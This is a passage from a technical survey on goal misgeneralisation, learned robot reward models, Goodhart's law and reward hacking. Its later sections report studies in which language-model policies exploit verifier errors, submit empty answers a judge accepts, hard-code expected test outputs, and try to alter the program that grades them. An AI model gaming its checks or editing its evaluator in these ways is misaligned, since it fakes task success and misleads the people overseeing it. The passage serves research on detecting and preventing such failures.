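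Adding the right kind of variety worked much better. Goal generalisation improved greatly when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also learned to find coins elsewhere. But agents trained to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept relying on its location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

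*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. It calls a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the right one. Training on such levels can never make the policy abandon the wrong goal, however many there are.

Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and the coin is away from the right-hand end in 1% of training levels. A policy that always runs right then has an average return at most 0.01 below that of the best policy. If training can stop at any policy within 0.02 of the best, it may stop at this one. If the coin is away from the right-hand end in 90% of later levels, and ignoring it lowers the return by more than 0.5 in each, the policy's average return falls more than 0.45 below the best. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but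 doesn't show that it is likely.

Their remedy is to have a second algorithm look for the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best return, and to train the policy on those. If the policy ignores the coin, the rare levels that expose this become common in training. In their grid-world experiments, methods of this type were more robust than ordinary training, though they sometimes failed too. The method needs a reliable reward in these unusual levels. A goal classifier trained on ambiguous examples can't provide one, so this remedy for goal misgeneralisation doesn't carry over.

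When the training examples fit more than one goal, the goal an agent learns depends on which features the network learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, then had each agent choose between two objects in 276 pairings. Shape usually mattered more than colour. They also fitted one score per object for each agent and, in about 90% of held-out pairs, could use the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often. Preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a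 different goal object, so an agent's current task is not enough to predict what it will pursue elsewhere.

### Reward models that read an instruction

A written instruction could specify the goal when photographs fit more than one. "Open the middle drawer" identifies the drawer, as long as the reward model has learned to connect "middle" with the right one. RoboReward and Robometer both take a video and an instruction, so their training data determine how much they need to use the wording.

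RoboReward gives a whole attempt one score, from 1 for no relevant change to 5 for meeting every requirement. Its developers fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Most of their videos came from collections of successful demonstrations, so they had to create failures, partly by changing a video's instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove scores 5 for that task but 1 for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short, before the task was finished. After another model had filtered the labels, the training set had 45,072 scored examples.

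Without these artificial failures, the smaller model's average error on the five-point scale rose from 0.85 to 1.45 over the whole test set. On the part of the test set with natural failures from a single type of robot, the error hardly changed (0.81 with the artificial failures and 0.80 without), so a designer who tested only on that type of robot would have missed the problem.

*RoboReward* also reports that a reward model's accuracy on stored attempts is a good guide to how well it trains a policy with reinforcement learning. In three simulated tasks, the correlation between this accuracy and the policy's performance was 0.83. On a real arm, training with the larger model raised success from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With rewards from a person, success rose to 75% and 90%. Each success rate comes from 20 trials and doesn't show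 what the robot did when it failed.

Robometer, also based on Qwen3-VL, has 4 billion parameters and takes eight images from each video. For demonstrations, the target for its progress estimate rises evenly over time, so the fourth of eight images has a target of 0.5. Failed attempts have no such scale, so for these the model learns to predict which of two videos better completes the task, using a cross-entropy loss as in preference comparisons. This let the developers include many failed attempts in their data, which has more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and human bodies.

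*Robometer* also pairs videos from different tasks and sets the progress target to zero for the video that doesn't match the instruction, so that the model learns to use the instruction. In tests with new scenes, Robometer separated matching from non-matching videos and instructions better than its competitors. In the paper's reinforcement learning experiments, RoboReward gave top scores for handling the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the wrong behaviour. Training with Robometer raised a policy's success rate on a single-stage task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for the smaller RoboReward model. On a two-stage task, the policy trained with Robometer reached 70% and the one trained with RoboReward reached 20%.

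Many of these mismatched pairs are easy to recognise. A model can distinguish "open the drawer" from "pick up the cup" without identifying which drawer the instruction refers to.

### Opening the right drawer, and the wrong one

*CriticHack*, a preprint from October 2026, tested this finer distinction. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The drawer above it was already partly open. In a *wrong-object failure*, the arm failed at this task and pulled the upper drawer open more than 20 millimetres further. The simulator measured the outcomes independently of the reward model.

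The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. Each training run consisted of 40 rounds of 126 attempts. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over five runs each for Robometer and the simulator's signal, and three for RoboReward.

| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
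|---|---|---|
| Simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer was open | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |

With Robometer, success and wrong-object failures both increased in every run. The simulator's signal increased success at least as much without a clear change in wrong-object failures, so the task and the learning algorithm can't explain the difference. Robometer's published training recipe, which adds progress rewards and ends attempts when it detects success, gave nearly the same result as RoboReward (+5.7 and +11.1).

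The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. Three policies trained on each reward ran 40 trials each on a matching cabinet, without further training. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 10.0% after training on the simulator's signal and 24.2% after training on Robometer. The 14.2-point gap between the two rewards has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points, so its size is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain it. Success rose from 10.8% to 20.0% with the simulator's signal and to 17.5% with Robometer, but the difference between the two rewards is too small to be conclusive.

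An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have thought the Robometer training had worked. Comparing perceived with true success, as in the SOLE-R1 study, might not have revealed a problem either, since both rose.

### How a good accuracy figure hid the fault

A common measure of a reward model is its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts, but only 0.539 when the only failures included were wrong-object failures.

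The overall figure is an average over the kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer, or 17%. The others were mostly attempts in which little happened, and for these the AUROC was .914. The calculation is

0.17 × .539 + 0.83 × .914 = .850.

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about .76. *CriticHack* reports a less extreme case from an experiment with another starting policy, which had already trained with both reward models. Across that experiment's attempts, Robometer scored wrong-object failures higher than successes more often than not (AUROC .372), but the overall AUROC was still .813.

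Robometer could recognise the type of task but not which drawer the instruction meant. *CriticHack* tested this by replacing "open the middle drawer" with "open the top drawer" and scoring the same videos again. The average score of attempts that had opened the middle drawer should have dropped, but it rose from .68 to .75. Attempts that had opened the top drawer now matched the instruction, yet their average barely changed, from .62 to .60. With "pick up the cup", both averages fell below .02. RoboReward failed the same test, with average scores of 4.91 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top one.

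This matches the test for ambiguous examples. Both models behaved as if the goal were to open a drawer. More training videos that pair an instruction with a completely different task wouldn't correct that. *CriticHack* recommends adding videos of the same action on another object in the scene.

### Which outcomes become more common

Training could make the wrong-drawer failure more common without Robometer scoring it higher than success. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each attempt's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If all attempts with the same outcome have the same reward, each outcome's share of attempts changes by the same rule.

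In the drawer task, the starting shares are 17% for success, 14% for the wrong object and 69% for other failures. With illustrative rewards of .70, .65 and .20 and β = 0.3, the three products are 0.17 × 10.31 = 1.75, 0.14 × 8.73 = 1.22 and 0.69 × 1.95 = 1.34. Dividing each by their sum, 4.32, gives new shares of 41%, 28% and 31%. The table adds results for two weaker penalties.

| β | Success | Wrong object | Other failure |
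|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 28% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 33% | 2% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 6% | 0% |

At first, both successes and wrong-object failures replace low-scoring attempts. The slightly higher reward for success starts to matter only when few low-scoring attempts are left. When the penalty is strong and the policy therefore changes little, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average over all attempts. Here, wrong-object failures become more common because their average reward is .65 and the overall average is .35. The measured averages for Robometer were .61 and .32.

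Individual attempts support this account. In the five Robometer runs from the other starting policy, 302 failures that were not wrong-object failures became successes after training, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

The last row of the table assumes that all attempts with the same outcome get the same reward. In reality their scores vary, and strong optimisation favours the highest-scoring attempts. If those are wrong-object attempts, success eventually falls. This happened in a separate experiment where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that set the arm's movements. Out of 64 attempts, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 in one run and from 14 to 53 in another, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4.

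The rule predicts 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures when applied to the individual scores from the main drawer experiment. The measured increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points over all eight Robometer runs, including three repetitions. *CriticHack* chose β to match the reward gain measured after training, which makes the agreement less impressive. The rule also only reweights what the starting policy already does, whereas training can produce new behaviour.

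### Predictions before training

A stacking task was a stronger test because *CriticHack* fixed its predictions before the training runs. The arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, not its colour. Stacking the decoy therefore replaced stacking the correct cube, so the relevant comparison was between the scores for these two outcomes.

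Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks that used the cube from the second position. When a nearly red decoy was in that position and the correct cube was in the first, decoy stacks averaged .67 and correct stacks .55. This pattern implied that training on Robometer would produce more decoy stacks, and their share rose from 20% to 69%. Training on the true success signal eliminated them.

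With the two cubes swapped, the rule predicted no increase, and decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero. They fell by the same amount in a third arrangement, which had the correct cube in the first position and a mix of nearly red and blue decoys. Success reached 88% with the cubes swapped and 84% in the third arrangement. The same reward model can therefore be harmful or harmless depending on the cubes' positions.

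The swapped arrangement also shows that the rule requires some judgment, because the person applying it has to know which outcomes the policy can exchange for one another. Decoy stacks there averaged .52, well above the overall average of .34, so the comparison used for the drawers would have wrongly predicted an increase. Comparing decoy stacks with correct stacks, which averaged .73, gave the correct prediction.

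*CriticHack* turns the rule into a check before training. The designer runs the starting policy, labels the outcomes, scores the attempts and sees whether wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they compete with. This took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check gave the right answer in all nine experiments, seven of which had predictions made in advance. But the designer has to think of the failure first, because nobody can label an outcome that hasn't been defined.

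### Removing the reward for the wrong object

A weaker form of training doesn't fix the problem, because wrong-object failures still increase from the beginning, though more slowly. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" doesn't work either, because Robometer doesn't distinguish the drawers correctly.

The repair in *CriticHack* changes the images that Robometer receives. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, leaves the arm and the named object as they were, and renders the eight images again. If the arm opened only the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its original position, so the attempt no longer looks like progress. The average score of wrong-object failures dropped from .61 to .19, below the new overall average of .27. In the illustrative calculation,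 lowering the reward for these failures from .65 to .20 would change the result for β = 0.3 to 52% success, 8% wrong object and 40% other failures.

Policies trained on the re-rendered images improved their success at the drawer task by 14.1 points, while wrong-object failures changed by only 1.9 points. These results were almost the same as with the simulator's own signal. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the drawer policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% after ordinary Robometer training. Success rates were about the same.

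Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset itself. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. Under this rule, the drawer policy's successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had nudged another drawer by at least a millimetre.

An ordinary goal classifier with suitable negative examples also worked. *CriticHack* trained a small one on 384 attempts with outcome labels from the simulator, including attempts by policies trained on a learned reward. The policy that had already trained with both reward models was then trained further with this classifier as its only reward. Its success rate rose by 15.8 points, and wrong-object failures did not increase. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score did not clearly improve the result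 further. For this one task, a few hundred labels that covered the relevant mistake were more useful than a general model trained on a million recordings.

The evidence covers two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and only the drawer task was tested on a real arm. It shows that the fault can occur with two leading reward models, but not how often it occurs across the many tasks they are meant for. The repair also needs a scene that software can reset and render again. The real arm benefited because its policies had trained in a matching simulation. A robot that learns directly in a kitchen has no simulator that holds the exact position of every object, so a person would have to label the wrong-object attempts or collect new examples that show them.

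## The same pattern in other learned rewards

A goal classifier is one example of a proxy reward that a designer fits to one set of data and a policy then optimises over another. Once the policy mostly produces states or answers that are rare in the first set, the proxy reward can keep rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Laidlaw and colleagues note that rewards learned from human data often fail outside the range of behaviour in that data.

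### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising a proxy could make a policy worse. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

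Moving from π′ to π then raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. A tie under either reward doesn't count as a reversal.

In the invented bookshelf example with random-movement negatives, the classifier outputs 0.984 for a book in the left slot, 0.968 for the right slot and 0 for a book in the air. Suppose the proxy return for each attempt is the classifier's output for its last image. One policy always uses the left slot, another always uses the right slot, and a third never shelves the book. Their true returns are 1, 1 and 0, and their proxy returns are 0.984, 0.968 and 0. The true and proxy returns never rank two policies in opposite orders, so the rewards are unhackable on this set of policies.

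A fourth policy uses the left slot in 99% of attempts and leaves the book in the air in the other 1%. Its true return is 0.99 and its proxy return is 0.974. The policy that always uses the right slot has a higher true return but a lower proxy return, so the rewards are now hackable, even though the classifier scores every success higher than every failure.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is nearly unavoidable. On the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it is *trivial*, giving every policy the same return, or *equivalent* to the true reward, ranking all policies in the same order.

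The argument is short for policies that can toss a coin at the start of an attempt and remember the result. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Rescale both rewards so that these policies have returns of 1 and 0. Suppose another policy has a true return of 0.6 and a proxy return of 0.8. A policy that tosses a weighted coin to follow the best policy 70% of the time and the worst policy otherwise has a return of 0.7 under both rewards. It is better than the other policy under the true reward but worse under the proxy, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. To avoid every such reversal, each policy's two returns must be equal after rescaling. The paper also gives a proof for policies without memory, which is harder.

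The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies, since it also covers the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best proxy return. It covers the set of all nearly deterministic policies too. For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always a non-trivial unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from this finite-set result, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. A policy's visit counts are how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits counting for less.

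The same paper extends the idea to learned models of the environment, such as those in which *WoVR+* trains its policies. An error in the model's physics can cause two policies to be ranked in the wrong order, just as an error in the reward can. Such reversals are again essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, but learned models have no equivalent of the guarantee for finite sets.

Hackability is a very strict test for a proxy. Switching to the fourth bookshelf policy loses only 1% of the true reward, and a learning algorithm might never make that switch. The definition also counts behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return, which an algorithm is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge both points and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their theorem therefore rules out proving safety from the reward alone, but it doesn't show how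 much harm to expect. Fluri and colleagues' theorems, which start from a proxy's test error, address the expected harm more directly.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on a reference policy's behaviour, and it is hackable if the best policy under the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. The bookshelf classifier is not hackable by this definition, since its best policy always uses the left slot and always succeeds. If the best policy instead held the arm in a position that the classifier wrongly accepts and never shelved the book, the proxy would be hackable by either definition, provided the reference policy sometimes succeeded.

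### Selecting on noise and leaving the support

Definitions of hackability don't explain why the proxy and the true reward diverge. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which the table applies to invented cases involving the bookshelf.

| Type | Why the proxy stops tracking the goal | Bookshelf case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores are partly lucky errors | Some accepted images that hide the book's depth show near misses |
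| Extremal | High scores lie where the usual relation no longer holds | The arm is in a position that the training data lack |
| Causal | Someone acts on a feature that merely accompanies the goal | The arm is out of view in every goal photograph, so the robot moves it out of view |
| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals works on the proxy | An operator paid per accepted attempt stages the scene |

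In the simplest regressional case, the proxy score M is the true value G plus independent random noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected true value for a given score. If G and the noise are both normally distributed, G has mean μ and the noise has mean zero, it is

E[G | M = m] = μ + (m − μ) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)).

With a variance of 1 for the true value and 0.25 for the noise, the fraction is 0.8, so an attempt that scores 5 points above average is on average 4 points better. Under these assumptions, noise makes the proxy overestimate the selected attempts, but selecting for ever higher scores still raises the expected true reward.

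Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways extremal effects can arise. In the first, *model insufficiency*, the designer fits a relation that is roughly right for ordinary cases but omits terms that matter in the cases selection moves to. In the second, a *change in regime*, the relation itself is different at the extremes. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit.

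The false positives that a policy finds outside the range of the training data are examples of extremal Goodhart. Most are due to model insufficiency, meaning that the classifier fits its training data but is inaccurate beyond it. When the gripper covers the camera lens, the failure is closer to the broken wind gauge, because the image no longer depends on the book at all.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional type to interpolation and the extremal type to extrapolation, and describes extremal effects as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. It describes regressional effects as the easiest to beat, using Bayes' rule, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant write that nobody can avoid them. Both claims can be true, because multiplying every score's distance from the average by 0.8 corrects the forecast but leaves the attempts in the same order, so the same attempt still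 comes first.

More ordinary labelled images reduce regressional errors but do little to reduce extremal ones unless they show states that the policy will reach. VICE and RAQ therefore take their new training data from the policy's own attempts.

Too much optimisation of a proxy can be merely useless or harmful, depending on the gap between the proxy and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the useless case weak and the harmful case strong in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, and prove that which one occurs depends on the tail of the gap's distribution. Long tails, which make very large errors relatively common, favour the harmful case. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises these distinctions without assuming that the gap is independent of the goal.

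### True reward that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation in language models in 2022. Using human judges would have required an enormous number of judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, the *gold model*, and defined its scores as the true reward.

Gao and colleagues recorded which answer had the higher gold score in each of 100,000 pairs. They kept 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection. The gold model scored the results but was not used in the optimisation.

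They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the divergence has an exact formula, log n − (n − 1)/n. Two curves fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α and β differ between the methods and between proxy models. A larger α makes the initial gain faster, and a larger β makes the proxy's errors cancel the gain sooner. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

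The next table uses the best-of-n curve with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers per question, n | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain comes from the first 100 answers. The answer selected from 60,000 is worse than the one selected from 100, although its proxy score is higher.

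Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data only up to n = 1,000, and it successfully predicted the results when they later tested it up to n = 60,000. Their curve for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so optimization could go further before the true reward fell. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. The experiments compared only two policy sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In these experiments a KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn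 that other training settings might change this.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" relates the curves to the types of Goodhart effect. Selection on noise can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why the gold score later falls, at least under the assumptions of the formula above. The paper therefore attributes the β term mainly to extremal effects. This is an interpretation of the fitted curves, because the experiment did not separate the mechanisms.

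The reinforcement-learning curve also gives an estimate of what retraining the reward model is worth. Suppose designers divide a distance d into k equal rounds and train a new proxy before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

k × (d/k) × [α − β log(d/k)] = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

In a single round, the true reward peaks at βd, where d is the distance at the peak. Covering the same distance in four rounds would add βd log 4, or about 1.39βd, more than doubling the reward. Gao and colleagues derived the formula but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

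The gold model is also a weakness of the experiment. It is a neural network of the same general design as the proxies, so it may share more of their errors than a person would. The experiment also leaves out cases where the labels differ from what people want.

### When hacking takes over

Newer experiments often use an automatic check, called a verifier, as the reward. A program compares a language model's final answer with an answer key or runs the model's code on tests, and in some systems a second language model judges the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in verifiers.

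Several of these studies show that the proxy and the true reward can diverge during training. Gupta and Joshi cite *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), in which the reward from a fine-tuned judge diverged from true success near step 450. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that accuracy on school mathematics dropped from 71% to 31% when a model trained to score individual reasoning steps was used as the reward for whole answers.

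But the gap between the two rewards doesn't always grow. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), incomplete tests accepted some wrong programs and inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. Over 800 steps, the policy did not produce such programs more often, and its accuracy on separate tests hardly changed.

The timing of reward hacking is also less regular than Gao and colleagues' smooth curves might suggest. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs of language models on coding tasks with one of two known loopholes. It defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts exploit the loophole.

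A starting policy that exploited the loophole more often did not necessarily reach the onset of hacking sooner. With the same starting policy, the onset changed with the learning rate, the order of the tasks and the number of attempts per task, and it varied between runs with identical settings. Ordering tasks from easy to hard made hacking worse, and more attempts per task made the onset earlier.

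Deng and colleagues then built a simple simulator that tracks how often each task leads to a correct solution, a hack or neither. After fitting it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, they predicted the typical onset of hacking for eight unseen set-ups of a model with 4 billion. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each set-up. *CriticHack*'s check before training predicts which failure will become more common, while the simulator predicts when. The simulator needs earlier runs in the same environment and a reliable way to detect the hack, so it can't warn of a loophole that nobody has noticed.

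### Random errors and errors the policy can trigger

An automatic check is the closest relative of a goal classifier in language-model training, since it too gives a verdict of success or failure. Let ρ₊ be the share of wrong answers that it accepts and ρ₋ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, correct answers receive an average reward of 1 − ρ₋ and wrong ones receive ρ₊. The difference is

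J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋.

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, correct answers receive 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so J, the difference, is 0.7. Many algorithms subtract the average reward of a group of answers to the same question, which cancels the constant ρ₊ and leaves the original signal at 70% of its strength.

According to Gupta and Joshi, *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) predicts that learning slows as a positive J shrinks, stops when J is zero and collapses when J is negative, and the paper's coding experiments match this prediction. A model can therefore tolerate a lot of noise in its rewards as long as J stays positive. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), reversing the rewards for 40% of the questions lowers J to 0.2, but one model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test. With no rewards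 reversed, it reached 75.9%.

J doesn't fully determine how training turns out. Another model in the same study collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, even though J was 0.4. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, false positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same J. With J at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. A correct check gave a score of 20.8.

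The results change when the policy can control what triggers an error. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive *exploitable* if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) planted such errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing a certain word, the share of correct answers dropped from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a different trigger, the share levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

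The damage depended on the product of how often the starting policy produced the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger brought. A false positive rate measured before training reflects only the trigger's frequency. If one answer in a thousand contains a trigger that always causes a false positive, the checker looks nearly perfect before training but becomes useless once most answers contain the trigger.

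A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), can give such rare errors extra weight. It generates a group of answers to a question and scores each by

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose a group has eight answers. On a question of medium difficulty, four are correct and each gets a weight of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1. On a question too hard for the model, all eight are wrong, but the judge accepts one, which gets a weight of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about 2.6. An equally rare correct answer would get the same weight, but the model produces no correct answers to the hardest questions. The same problem arises when a robot's first reward comes from a false positive.

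Judges based on language models have false positives of this kind without anyone planting them. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026), as Gupta and Joshi summarise it, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed. The ten runs used the same judge but different random seeds. Within about 170 steps, the policies had mostly settled on giving empty answers, which the judge accepted.

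With only ten runs, the true rate of collapse could be anywhere from roughly 19% to 81%. But a designer who had trained only once would have had about an even chance of seeing no problem. The judge was the same in every run, so the designer could not have used its accuracy before training to predict which runs would fail.

The researchers then retrained the judge on false positives they had found in a separate search. The average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two sets of problems. New searches still found triggers that the retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. As with VICE, the correction covered the cases in the training data and some similar ones.

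Whether a checker tends to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones depends on the type of checker. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers to a set of mathematics problems and accepted no wrong ones. A language model that judged the same problems rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The rule's J is about 0.90 and the judge's is 0.50, but it may matter more that the rule produced no false positives in this test for the policy to find. In another study, a trained reward model showed the opposite tendency to the judge, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

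Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and many use mathematics problems that these models may have seen before. In one experiment, random rewards improved a Qwen model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause. Good results under heavy noise may therefore partly reflect what the model already knew. This doubt applies less to the finding about exploitable errors, because prior knowledge of the problems would raise accuracy, and accuracy fell in those runs.

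### Checks without training data

A judge model can fail for the same reason as a goal classifier, by extrapolating badly to answers unlike those in its training data. A hand-written program has no training data for the policy to move outside of. If it accepts a wrong answer, the code is running as written, and the flaw is a gap in the specification that can't be fixed by training on more examples.

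*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern. A model had to infer a logical rule, but a program checked only whether its answer sorted the given examples correctly. Some trained models listed the examples instead of finding a rule. From about step 250, the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward stalled. A check that also tested the answer's structure kept the gap between the two rewards near zero.

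That repair closed the gap for every answer of the same kind, whereas the retrained judges in *AdvJudge-Zero* were still vulnerable to new triggers. A programmer can also read a checker's code and look for gaps before training, which nobody can yet do reliably with the weights of a large network. But even a proof checker, which can guarantee that a proof establishes the formal statement, can't verify that the statement expresses the problem people meant.

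Tests for computer programs are an intermediate case. A test suite checks a program on a limited number of inputs and doesn't check the rest, much as training data don't determine a classifier's output on inputs unlike them. When researchers expanded the tests of a well-known coding benchmark 80-fold in 2023, language models' pass rates dropped by as much as 28.9%. More tests catch more faulty programs, just as more varied negative examples help a goal classifier reject more states that aren't the goal.

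Another difference is that a language model writes its judge's input directly, while a robot can influence its classifier only through a camera. In some coding environments, the model can also change the program that evaluates it. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which the policy tried this and failed, stopped trying for a while, and later succeeded. This happened most readily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward.

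Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) provide evidence in *EvilGenie* that gaps in the specification matter even without further training. They gave 154 hard programming problems, along with most of the tests, to three commercial coding agents built on models from 2025. Nine of the problems had faulty tests, which contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several valid answers. The agents wrote the expected test results into their programs in 9 of 27 attempts at these problems and in 4 of 435 attempts at the others.

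Part of this difference was almost inevitable, because an honest solution to some of the faulty problems had practically no chance of passing. The agents also could not learn from their scores, so the experiment shows which tasks lead to cheating but not how training would amplify it. A language model that reviewed the submissions afterwards recognised nearly all the clear cases of cheating. That is encouraging for detection, but the agents had not trained against this reviewer, and judges have failed when agents trained against them.
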